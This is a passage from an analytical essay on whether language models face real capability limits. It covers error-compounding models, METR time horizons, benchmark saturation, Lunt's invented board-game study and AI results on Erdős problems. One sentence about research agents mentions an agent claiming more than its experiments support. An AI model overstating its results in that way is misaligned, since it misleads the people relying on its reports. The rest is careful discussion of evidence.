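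Something else must then be able to show that the claim is false. Sotala wrote that he would reconsider if scaling began to improve generalisation again at its old rate, but he gave no measure and no date. A reader suggested a date, asking whether the observations would hold through late 2025, or perhaps the first half of 2026, but didn't suggest a measure. Sotala did revise his view in response to argument. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the situation, and he lowered this to 30% at most after a discussion in the comments. He also thought that recent models made fewer mistakes of this kind, so by his own account there had been some progress.

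Testing models on newly written tasks would keep the claim refutable. The sceptic first describes a class of tasks, such as puzzles that most adults can solve in ten minutes and that involve keeping track of several objects. Other people write 100 tasks from this description without trying them on any model, and some adults attempt them to confirm that they are easy. Before the test, the sceptic also states which systems count, what tools and budget they get, and what score by what date would refute the claim, such as 80% by the end of 2027. Each round needs new tasks because developers may be able to train on the ones already sent to their models.

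Smaller private tests are less informative. Sotala quotes someone who kept ten logic puzzles to measure progress towards AGI. The model o3-mini solved three of them, but with ten puzzles, that score is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The person had also never tried the puzzles on other people.

The sliding puzzle illustrates why the rules about tools matter. When Sotala first asked Claude how it would approach such puzzles in general, Claude described a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. A reader tried solving the puzzle by writing only text, as a model without tools would have to. The reader kept losing track of the pieces, but noticed the mistakes and found a 15-move solution. Firestone recommends placing machine-like constraints on people in this way. The reader's attempt suggests that the text format accounts for some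 of the difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the models failed to notice their mistakes.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule can combine several such results. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a claim like Sotala's holds. (The record of famous claims might justify a higher figure, but this claim must also concern something that the tasks that matter can't do without.) The odds are then 1 to 9. Progress on the ability turns out to be flat, which would have a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. That is three times likelier, so the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. The claim then passes a fresh-sample test, meaning that models fail the new tasks as it predicted. If this has a 90% chance of happening when the claim is true and 45% when it is false, the odds double:

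(1/9) × 3 × 2 = 6/9, or a probability of 40%

If the models had succeeded at the new tasks instead, the claim's probability would have dropped from 25% to about 6%. A test like this can weaken the claim more than it can strengthen it, so a sceptic who agrees to one beforehand deserves some credit.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that, once we know whether the claim is true, flat progress doesn't help predict the result of the fresh-sample test. That is unlikely. Suppose the claim is false and progress was flat only because developers hadn't worked on such tasks. Models would then probably fail the fresh tasks for the same reason, perhaps 75% of the time instead of 45%. The second ratio would fall from 2 to 1.2, and the final probability would be about 29%, not 40%. If flat progress made failure on the fresh tasks certain whether or not the claim was true, the second test would add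 no evidence, and the probability would stay at 25%.

An experiment on the proposed cause would provide more independent evidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model on whatever is supposedly missing and another on the same amount of something else, then test both on the fresh tasks. If only the first copy improved, the proposed cause would be much more credible, but developers would also know how to remove the limit.

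## How to tell slow progress from no progress

An ability can improve for years while the score meant to measure it stays at zero. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 0.6% of the 100-step proofs from earlier sections. With 99% accuracy per step it completes 37%, and with 99.9% it completes about 90%. On a test of 100 such proofs, the 95% model has a 55% chance of scoring zero.

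A model that can never do one of a task's 100 steps will score zero, however well it does the other 99. So we can't tell from a score stuck at zero whether the task differs in kind from those the model has mastered or only in degree.

### Errors that multiply and errors that models fix

The percentages are values of q^n, the probability that a model gets all n steps right if it gets each one right with probability q. This assumes that every step is equally hard and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another.

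Without the second assumption, an average accuracy of 95% per step is little help in predicting how often a model will get a whole proof right. If every attempt at a 100-step proof contains five wrong steps, the model never succeeds. If one attempt in 20 is wrong at every step and the other 19 are perfect, it succeeds 95% of the time. A model that either knows the right method or doesn't will be closer to the second case.

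Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose the model notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. The chance that a step ends up right is then

1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)

If the model's first attempt at each step is right 95% of the time (q = 95%) and it repairs none of its errors, it completes 0.6% of the proofs. If q stays at 95% but the model repairs 80% of its errors, each step ends up right 99% of the time and it completes 37% of the proofs. If it repairs 98% of its errors, it completes 90% of the proofs.

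In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model that uses time instead of steps. If an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (counted in human working time), its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was about an hour, so the prediction was roughly right.

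But METR's own curve fits that figure at least as well, and it predicts more success on long tasks. On a task five times as long as the horizon, Ord's formula gives a 3% chance of success, while METR's with k = 1 gives 17%. If the higher estimate is right, the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that gets through the early stages has usually understood the job. The Apple puzzle experiments don't fit a constant rate well either. Ord's model is a useful rough guide to why long tasks are hard, but it is not reliable enough to show that a particular failure must have some other cause.

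### Why equal gains look unequal

Scores would follow a curve even if models improved at a perfectly steady rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale with a formula that is now behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary measure kept by the research organisation Epoch AI:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

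C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α controls how sharply the score responds to a change in capability. It is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and the benchmark then responds strongly to models near that level but hardly at all to others, as *A benchmark is a sensor* points out. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With α = 1, equal steps in capability give these scores:

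| C − D | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The first step adds less than two percentage points, while the two middle steps add 38 each. Someone who saw only the first two scores would think the model was barely improving, and someone who saw only the last two might think it had hit a limit. Ho and colleagues note that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

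They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The data don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, they would take about 3.6 years to go from 1.8% to 11.9% on a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, but only 11 months on one four times as steep. A year or two of low scores is therefore weak evidence of a barrier unless we know the slope.

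The formula is least useful for the benchmarks that matter most to this dispute, those on which nearly every model scores close to zero. A wide range of difficulty estimates fits those scores about equally well, and Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Anyone who thinks some tasks need an ability that the others don't would also reject the formula's assumption that a single number describes a model's capability.

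### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On several kinds of arithmetic, for example, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. If abilities did appear this way, a score of zero would be almost no help in predicting how the next model would do.

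Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

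Both sides were partly right. A sum with four of its five digits correct is useless to anyone who needs the exact answer, so the jump in usefulness is real. But a researcher who had counted correct digits would have expected it.

Later studies have mostly examined when scores are predictable. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of models that developers had trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only 2% of models would exceed. This boundary rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, even though larger pretrained models often scored lower than smaller ones before the further training. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was the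 hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where newer models kept exceeding the boundary. So smooth curves are common, but a forecast based on pretraining computation can still fail when training methods are changing quickly.

### Flat at the top, or flat at the bottom?

Scores on a saturated benchmark are flat because they are near the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are too close to tell apart but well below the highest score anyone can expect. They note that later advances in architecture, training or evaluation may end stagnation. Stagnation could reflect a limit of current models, but it could equally reflect noise or faulty questions. For example, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, had automatic checks that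 rejected correct solutions.

Akhtar and colleagues classified 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, but that number depends heavily on how they counted questions. Their index, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected random error. To stop very large tests from dominating, it calculates that error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the actual number. If a test has 400 questions and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the actual number of questions, it would be about 0.01. In their own checks, changing how they counted questions moved about four fifths of the benchmarks into a different category, although the ranking stayed similar.

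The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test that models have mastered looks the same as one on which they are all stuck at 10%. A sceptic who cites a flat benchmark also has to check how high the scores are and how good the questions are.

### Looking for a second ability

If some tasks need an ability that others don't, models that score similarly on one group should sometimes score differently on the other. Researchers use factor analysis to look for such patterns across many tests. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

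Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this to its collection of benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and nearly all benchmarks contributed to it in the same direction, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. It was high for Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at using software tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

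One large component has at least two possible explanations, which the post calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability affects performance on everything. In the contingent case, unrelated abilities improve together because developers work on all of them at once. The post takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's focus on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, tasks could differ in kind and models could still improve at all of them, as long as developers funded work on each.

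Zhang and colleagues' results seem more favourable to sceptics. The first three components accounted for about 95% of the variation in models' scores on their six benchmarks. Only the first clearly rose with pretraining computation, while the best values of the other two stayed almost flat. This doesn't necessarily mean that there are two abilities that scaling doesn't improve.

A flat component doesn't necessarily mean that an ability has stopped improving. Suppose scores on two benchmarks rise from 20% and 30% to 60% and 70%. Their sum rises from 50 to 130, while the difference between them stays at 10. A component that adds some scores and subtracts others can likewise stay flat while a model improves on every benchmark. Since the first component captures the improvement that the benchmarks share, we should expect the others to be flatter.

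The finding also covers only pretraining computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which tests mostly knowledge. Better training can therefore improve an ability a great deal without a larger model. None of the six benchmarks involves long research projects or learning a job, so the result leaves open whether those need something else.

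Factor analysis can find a second ability only after some models have begun to acquire it. If every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so the task can't show up in any component. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a partial solution, which is to rate every test question on 18 kinds of demand chosen in advance. Researchers can then check whether failures become more common as one particular demand increases, even if no model has yet passed the hardest questions.

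### Categories or a continuum?

A second dimension wouldn't settle whether tasks fall into two separate groups. The psychologist Paul Meehl studied the same question about mental disorders. For example, he asked whether people either have or lack a vulnerability to schizophrenia, or whether everyone has it to some extent. He called the methods he developed taxometrics.

One of them needs three measures that all tend to be higher in one group than in the other. The researcher sorts the cases by the first measure, cuts them into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two within each slice. If there really are two groups, and the measures are unrelated within each group, the covariance in a slice is

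P(1 − P) × d₁ × d₂

where P is the share of the slice that belongs to the higher group, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the groups' averages on the two measures. P(1 − P) is 0.25 in an evenly mixed slice and 0.09 in a slice that is 90% one group, so the covariance should peak in the middle and fall off on both sides. On a continuum there is normally no such peak.

For language models, the cases would be tasks, and the measures might be how much the score improves with longer reasoning, how much it improves with extra training on similar tasks, and how far models lag behind people. A clear peak across several hundred tasks would be better evidence for two kinds of task than a list of failures. However, measures on which most cases score near zero can produce a false peak, and the disputed tasks are the ones with scores near zero. In psychology, later and more careful studies found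 far fewer categories than the early ones had.

### METR's trend and where it stops

METR's time horizon avoids part of the problem with zeros, because it includes short tasks that weak models can do. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. (A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%.)

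In 2025 METR also estimated horizons from benchmarks in other fields. Horizons were an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. These figures are rough because METR had to estimate many of the human working times, but most of the horizons were growing quickly. Two minutes and an hour are about five doublings apart, so if the shorter horizon doubles every four months, it is about 20 months behind. A forecaster who had looked only at success rates on hour-long computer tasks could have mistaken that delay for a barrier.

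The trend has now reached the limit of what METR can measure. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If the published horizons levelled off there, that would show only that the test suite needed longer tasks.

The tasks may also explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's suite combines a set of very short software actions with a set of longer jobs. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a long job is roughly a chain of short actions, so a small gain in reliability per action makes a larger difference to the whole job. A model improving at a constant rate would then seem to speed up as it moved from the short actions to the longer jobs, and scores do rise more steeply near that transition. Lewis suspects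 a similar effect in Epoch's index, where benchmarks released from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, but he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

### Lewis's objection

Lewis's main argument is that nobody has a proper scale for AI capability, one on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. We can use existing measures to determine that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say they are 50% better.

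Of the two best-known measures, Epoch's index looks like a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizon grows exponentially. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same trend on different scales. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were the right unit of capability, that one update would be a larger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of only about 1.3, compared with nearly six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

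Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a ten-point gain is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the spacing between scores depends on the choice of curve. Replacing the index's logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores about equally well. He accepts that this choice barely affects the overall trend. He worries more about the assumption that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, because without it the data can only rank models.

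A commenter on *General capability* asked whether there was any relevant measure on which models weren't improving substantially and, if not, whether the exact shape of the curve mattered for most purposes. Another pointed out that the measures are correlated. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Lewis agreed that such correlations partly support the idea of general capability, but said they don't support any claim about the size of a gain.

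To tell whether an ability is improving at all, we only need the order of the scores. Stretching or squeezing the axis doesn't change whether a line is flat or rising. So despite Lewis's objection, we can still test the claim that models have made no progress on original ideas over three generations. The objection does undermine claims that progress has slowed down or sped up, because these depend on the spacing between scores. A sceptic who predicts a sharp slowdown needs to choose a unit that matters in its own right, such as the number of months until models can do 80% of a stated set of jobs. Lewis similarly recommends arguing about specific questions using the indicators relevant to them.

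But order is useful only if the measure tracks the right thing. One reader replied that every measurable feature of AI writing, such as grammar and vocabulary, had improved, but that the writing itself hadn't. Another thought the largest models had got a little better and doubted that any company was really trying to produce good writing. These were personal impressions, which readers could test by comparing passages from several generations of models without knowing which model wrote each one.

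### Measuring progress when nearly every attempt fails

The most direct remedy is to give partial credit. In the 100-step proof, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes nine steps on average before its first error, and one that gets 95% right completes 19. Fifty attempts by each model would usually show the difference, even if neither finished a proof. But the credit has to cover the step in dispute. If a proof depends on one original idea, a model could get better at the routine lines around it without coming any closer to having the idea.

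Many attempts at the same problem can reveal a small chance of success. A model that succeeds 0.6% of the time has a 91% chance of at least one success in 400 attempts, while one that succeeds 1 time in 38,000 has about a 1% chance. This method works only if somebody can recognise a correct result. Researchers should also run a program that guesses at random, because with enough attempts it will solve some problems too.

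Researchers can use easier versions of a task to predict how often a model should succeed at the full one. If a task has ten steps instead of 100, models that get 90%, 95% and 99% of steps right succeed in 35%, 60% and 90% of attempts. The full task is as long as ten of these short versions in a row, so a model that completes 60% of them should complete about 0.6% of full tasks, or about 12 in 2,000 attempts. The chance of it completing none through bad luck is about 1 in 140,000. If it does complete none, it is more likely that its errors become more common in longer tasks or that the full task contains something the short versions leave out. Researchers can look at where the attempts fail to find out which.

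Researchers can also compare the suspect tasks with control tasks on which models start at the same low score. Suppose models succeed at 2% of 1,000 tasks in each group, and two generations later they succeed at 12% of the control tasks. On the logistic model, a group that responds half as steeply should have reached about 5% by then, or 50 successes instead of 20. If the suspect group is still at 2%, a flat stretch of the curve is no longer a good explanation, unless that group responds much less than half as steeply. Before calling the result a barrier, researchers would also need to check that developers hadn't trained their models on tasks like the control tasks.

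## Applying known ideas and producing new ones

Many people suspect that language models can apply existing ideas but can't produce new ones. Lunt's distinction between shallow and deep thinking is a version of this. In a follow-up to his predictions, he wrote that shallow thinking uses existing insights, while deep thinking takes far more computation because it searches a vast space of possibilities for new ones.

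Lunt's example of deep thinking is the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. It played millions of games against itself in three days and discovered strong strategies. Lunt estimates that playing one game with the finished program takes 10 to 100 billion times less computation than training it did, because the program only applies what training found. He thinks language models resemble the finished program, except that they got most of their insights from human writing. An AI that could have new ideas on request would have to run the way AlphaGo Zero trained. He guessed very roughly that this would take at least a million times the computing power of GPT-4.5. If computing power grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, reaching that level would take about 17 years.

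That estimate reflects AlphaGo Zero's method more than the task. People who take up Go find decent strategies within hundreds of games, so there must be more efficient ways to search. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also amounts to a search during training. Lunt granted that a model could in theory also search while it runs, by playing practice games in its chain of thought and noting what it learned. He expected this to take an absurd amount of time and money.

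### Is the problem exponential, or only the perfect answer?

Lunt based the distinction on computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. A problem of size 50 takes 2,500 steps if the number of steps grows like n² (polynomial growth), but about 10^15 if it grows like 2^n (exponential growth). Lunt argued that curing cancer, designing better chips and writing best-selling novels all take exponential time, so no simple step-by-step process can do them.

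But usually only finding a perfect answer takes exponential time, and people don't find perfect answers either. Mathematicians have proved that perfect play takes exponential time in a version of chess with boards of any size. Lunt himself wrote that perfect chess is out of the question and that players learn rules of thumb for discarding bad moves. Playing well can be much easier than playing perfectly. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a list of towns, but a fast method known since the 1970s always finds a route at most 50% longer, as long as a detour is never shorter than going direct.

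If curing cancer required an exhaustive search, people couldn't do it either, so models would be no worse off. A sceptic needs to explain why people are better than models at finding good rules of thumb, and no theorem about complexity shows that they are. Complexity theory also classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, but curing cancer is a single problem with no input size to vary.

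Lunt at first wrote in a footnote that he didn't know whether the two kinds of thinking were fundamentally different, but that a practical difference was enough for his forecast. When a commenter challenged him, he called the distinction "real and fundamental", arguing that deep thinking takes more than polynomial time, but his position in the footnote is easier to defend.

Lunt also made two incompatible assumptions about checking answers. He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that creative leaps would have no special value if problems with easily checked answers were also easy to solve. Elsewhere, Lunt argued that deep thinking can't have a simple benchmark because nobody can quickly check the answer to an arbitrary exponential problem. Finding a mathematical proof is the kind of problem Aaronson described, since a computer can often check a fully written-out proof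 in minutes even if people looked for it for decades. So on Lunt's first assumption, unsolved mathematics problems should be a good test of deep thinking.

### Ninety board games

A reader had suggested a simpler test. Lunt could invent some board games, have several generations of models play them against each other and against people, and see whether the models improved. The reader expected GPT-5 to make mostly legal moves but play worse than the average person.

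Lunt ran a version of this in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* (2025). He used chess, Go on a small board and Connect 4, and invented a similar game for each, called Fantastical Chess, Shove, and Hugs and Kisses. The six players were four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, a program that moved at random, and a team of five of his friends and relatives, who took turns so that nobody played the same game twice. Each pair of players met once at each game, for 90 games in all.

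His measure of complexity was the number of moves available on a turn, about 35 in chess and at most seven in Connect 4. To consider every sequence of a move, a reply and another move, a chess player has to look at 35³, or about 43,000, possibilities. In Connect 4 there are at most 343. Lunt reasoned that shallow calculation is enough for the simple games but that the complex ones reward insight. He made three predictions:

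- The gap between older and newer models would be smaller on complex games.
- Models would do worse against people on complex games.
- Models would do worse on the invented games than on the classic ones.

With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the most a player could score on each pair of games was 10:

| Games | Random | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
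| Connect 4, Hugs and Kisses | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Go, Shove | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Chess, Fantastical Chess | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |

The third prediction failed. The four models scored a total of 28 points on the classic games and 30.5 on the invented ones. This counts against the view that models mostly apply what they have read, because nobody had written about the invented games. Lunt's explanation was that even GPT-5 hadn't memorised enough about chess for it to matter.

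Lunt thought the results clearly supported the second prediction, but the people's low total on the simple games comes from one invented game, Hugs and Kisses. They scored 1 point out of 5 on it and between 4 and 5 on every other game. They also played GPT-5 only twice on the complex games and twice on the simple ones. Even if they won both complex games (the published totals don't rule out a draw in one) and lost both simple ones, players evenly matched at both kinds of game would produce that result one time in 16.

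The evidence for the first prediction is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 led GPT-3.5 by 7 points on the simplest pair and 5.5 on the most complex, as Lunt expected, but by 9 on the middle pair. The games involving people also distort the comparison. GPT-5 won all ten of its simple games, including two against people, but lost points to people in the complex ones. If we count only the games between computer players, the totals imply a lead of between 5 and 6 points on both the simplest and the most complex pair.

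Lunt also calculated chess-style ratings, which put the gap at 1,670 points for the simple games and 1,211 for the complex ones. He warned that ratings for different sets of games aren't comparable, so these gaps aren't either. His method assumes that a player's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Under that assumption, a player who wins every match has no finite best-fitting rating. GPT-5 won every match in the two simple games, so a technical setting in the software determined how high its rating was.

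Lunt's observations of the games may be more informative than the scores. The models kept to obvious strategies. People often blundered early, then worked out how a game functioned and came back to win. One strategy they found was to move a piece called the Alchemist into enemy lines to blow up several pieces. But Lunt knew who was playing when he made these judgments. Many of the models' worst mistakes also had little to do with insight. GPT-4.1 lost its queen to a lone king, and even GPT-5 missed wins that were one move away. Avoiding such mistakes requires looking only one move ahead, which counts as shallow thinking by Lunt's definition.

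A reader objected that the models had improved on complex games too. Lunt replied that complex games also reward shallow thinking, and that he had only predicted a smaller improvement on them. His reply is consistent, but it means no amount of improvement on complex games would refute him as long as simple games improved more. He called the study a pilot and said it wasn't hard proof of anything.

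### Games that a model invented

In a larger study published a few months earlier, *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent and code 1,000 two-player games. For each game they trained a program by having it play against itself. They discarded games that didn't work, and games in which no trained program could reliably beat the one they planned to use as the opponent. This left 126 games, and each language model played each of them 30 times.

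Models without reasoning training won 7% to 10% of their games, while reasoning models won 31% to 36%. The games were new, so memorised strategies can't explain much of that difference. In one game that Verma and colleagues describe, o1 left its own side undefended while trading pieces, and one of its pieces never moved. Reasoning training evidently helps with planning in unfamiliar games, but the reasoning models were still poor at it.

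The study compared models with trained programs, so it can't show whether the models were catching up with people. Many of the games were also simple. In one, which a player could win by calculation alone, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, until one of them has no move left.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the same kind because the player also has to discover the rules. GPT-6 Astra did far better on it than any model did in 2025. Lunt could fairly say that he had allowed for this, since he predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would beat a wide variety of video games it hadn't played before. But if models can do that without deep thinking, it is hard to see why losing at unfamiliar board games should show that they lack it.

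### Belief propagation and new paradigms

Byrnes made a narrower claim in the online discussion with Kokotajlo and others, arguing that AI research includes different kinds of work and that AI might speed up some without speeding up others. Devising the approach behind AlphaGo or language models is more fundamental than implementing and debugging an existing plan. On this view, AI could automate most engineering without the next paradigm arriving any sooner.

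Byrnes's example was belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities in a network of connected facts. Each point in the network repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of the information it has so far. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published the method in 1982. Byrnes argued that it hadn't appeared earlier because nobody had thought of it, not because computing power was short, since a 1960s mainframe could have run it and social scientists had had suitable data since the 1800s. He doubted that large numbers of automated engineers would have produced it any sooner.

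Radford Neal, a statistician who had worked on the method, replied that Robert Gallager had already invented it around 1960 to correct errors in transmitted messages, and had published it in 1962. Neal and David MacKay recognised in the 1990s that the two methods were the same. Another participant added that each inventor had only part of the idea. Gallager accepted approximate answers but didn't notice that his method worked for probability problems in general. Pearl saw the general problem but wanted exact answers, which limited him to networks without loops. The breakthrough came from combining their insights. An AI that had read every paper in the 1960s might have pointed out Gallager's to anyone with a similar problem.

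The same participant made a similar point about AlphaGo. Programs had already used self-play, tree search and the relevant type of neural network. DeepMind combined them and found that the combination worked remarkably well. If combining known ideas can produce a new paradigm, then being able only to recombine ideas is not much of a limit on a language model.

Byrnes conceded that he had been wrong to contrast science with engineering in AI and to describe a spectrum as binary. He still thought AI might become less and less useful towards the end of the spectrum that requires insight. Automating insight might itself take a lot of insight, which would delay everything that depends on it.

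This is now a claim about speed. Suppose insight takes up 20% of researchers' time, and AI makes the other 80% ten times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

If models can't speed up 20% of the work, the whole can't go more than five times faster, however fast the other 80% becomes. This bottleneck would limit a sudden acceleration without causing a plateau, since people would go on having ideas at least as fast as before. It also lasts only until models get better at that 20%.

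### Open problems in mathematics

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which made the result useful retrieval rather than new mathematics.

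Models solved open problems in 2026. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing problems. The proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. As SiliconANGLE pointed out, mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and none of the ten results had been peer reviewed.

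Announcements like these don't show how often models fail. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, an OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many. Choosing the right question also seems to have mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that once people knew about one of the results, they got two other models to prove it too. (Knowing that a proof exists is itself a large hint.)

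*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures how often models resolve open conjectures. Bloom chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult among those open in August 2026. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. The other 63 remained unresolved, most of them after repeated attempts, 172 in all.

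One of the five, which dates from 1931, was the first problem on Bloom's list. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best sets anyone had found got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

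Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about whether this involves new ideas. They note that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everybody had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward variations on known methods. Bloom chose the 68 partly because he thought any solution would very probably contain important new ideas. His first impression was that Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of another also used three. The model was therefore probably not repeating one memorised argument, but mathematicians need time to judge how original the arguments are.

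Models had other successes too. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which that month released over 700 proofs by a model it hadn't made public. The Next Web reported that many of the released proofs had Lean versions and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. OpenAI's failures are again unknown, so we can't infer much about the model's success rate from the release.

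These results count heavily against the claim that language models can't find anything their training data doesn't contain. They also count against Lunt's view that long searches would be absurdly expensive. Astra's successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, although the whole set of experiments cost more than $220,000. A sceptic can still object that people chose the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom also point this out, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. Byrnes was already talking about new concepts in 2024, so for him this objection isn't a retreat from an earlier position. Nobody has run a comparable test of whether models can find good questions.

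### An enzyme and two research projects

Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell who had the idea. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude's contribution depended on those findings, the case shows at most that a model can help develop other people's ideas. Settling this would require a record of what the group told Claude and what Claude added.

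A test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) bears more directly on Byrnes's claim. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

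Byrnes would expect this pattern, but two projects are a very small sample, and a paper's authors may prefer work that resembles their own. An agent can also fail at research for reasons other than a lack of ideas, such as claiming more than its experiments support. A result for GPT-5.6 Sol may also not hold for the next model, since Sol resolved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures and Astra resolved some.

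### Scoring the distinction

Here is how the two versions do on the six criteria for a principled difference:

| Criterion | Lunt: models can't find new insights | Byrnes: new paradigms are harder to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind definition | Fails, since the answer depends on what was in the training data | Doubtful, since specialists disagreed about AlphaGo |
| Backtest | Unclear, since people disagree about which past gains needed insight | Passes, since no earlier gain was a paradigm that a model invented |
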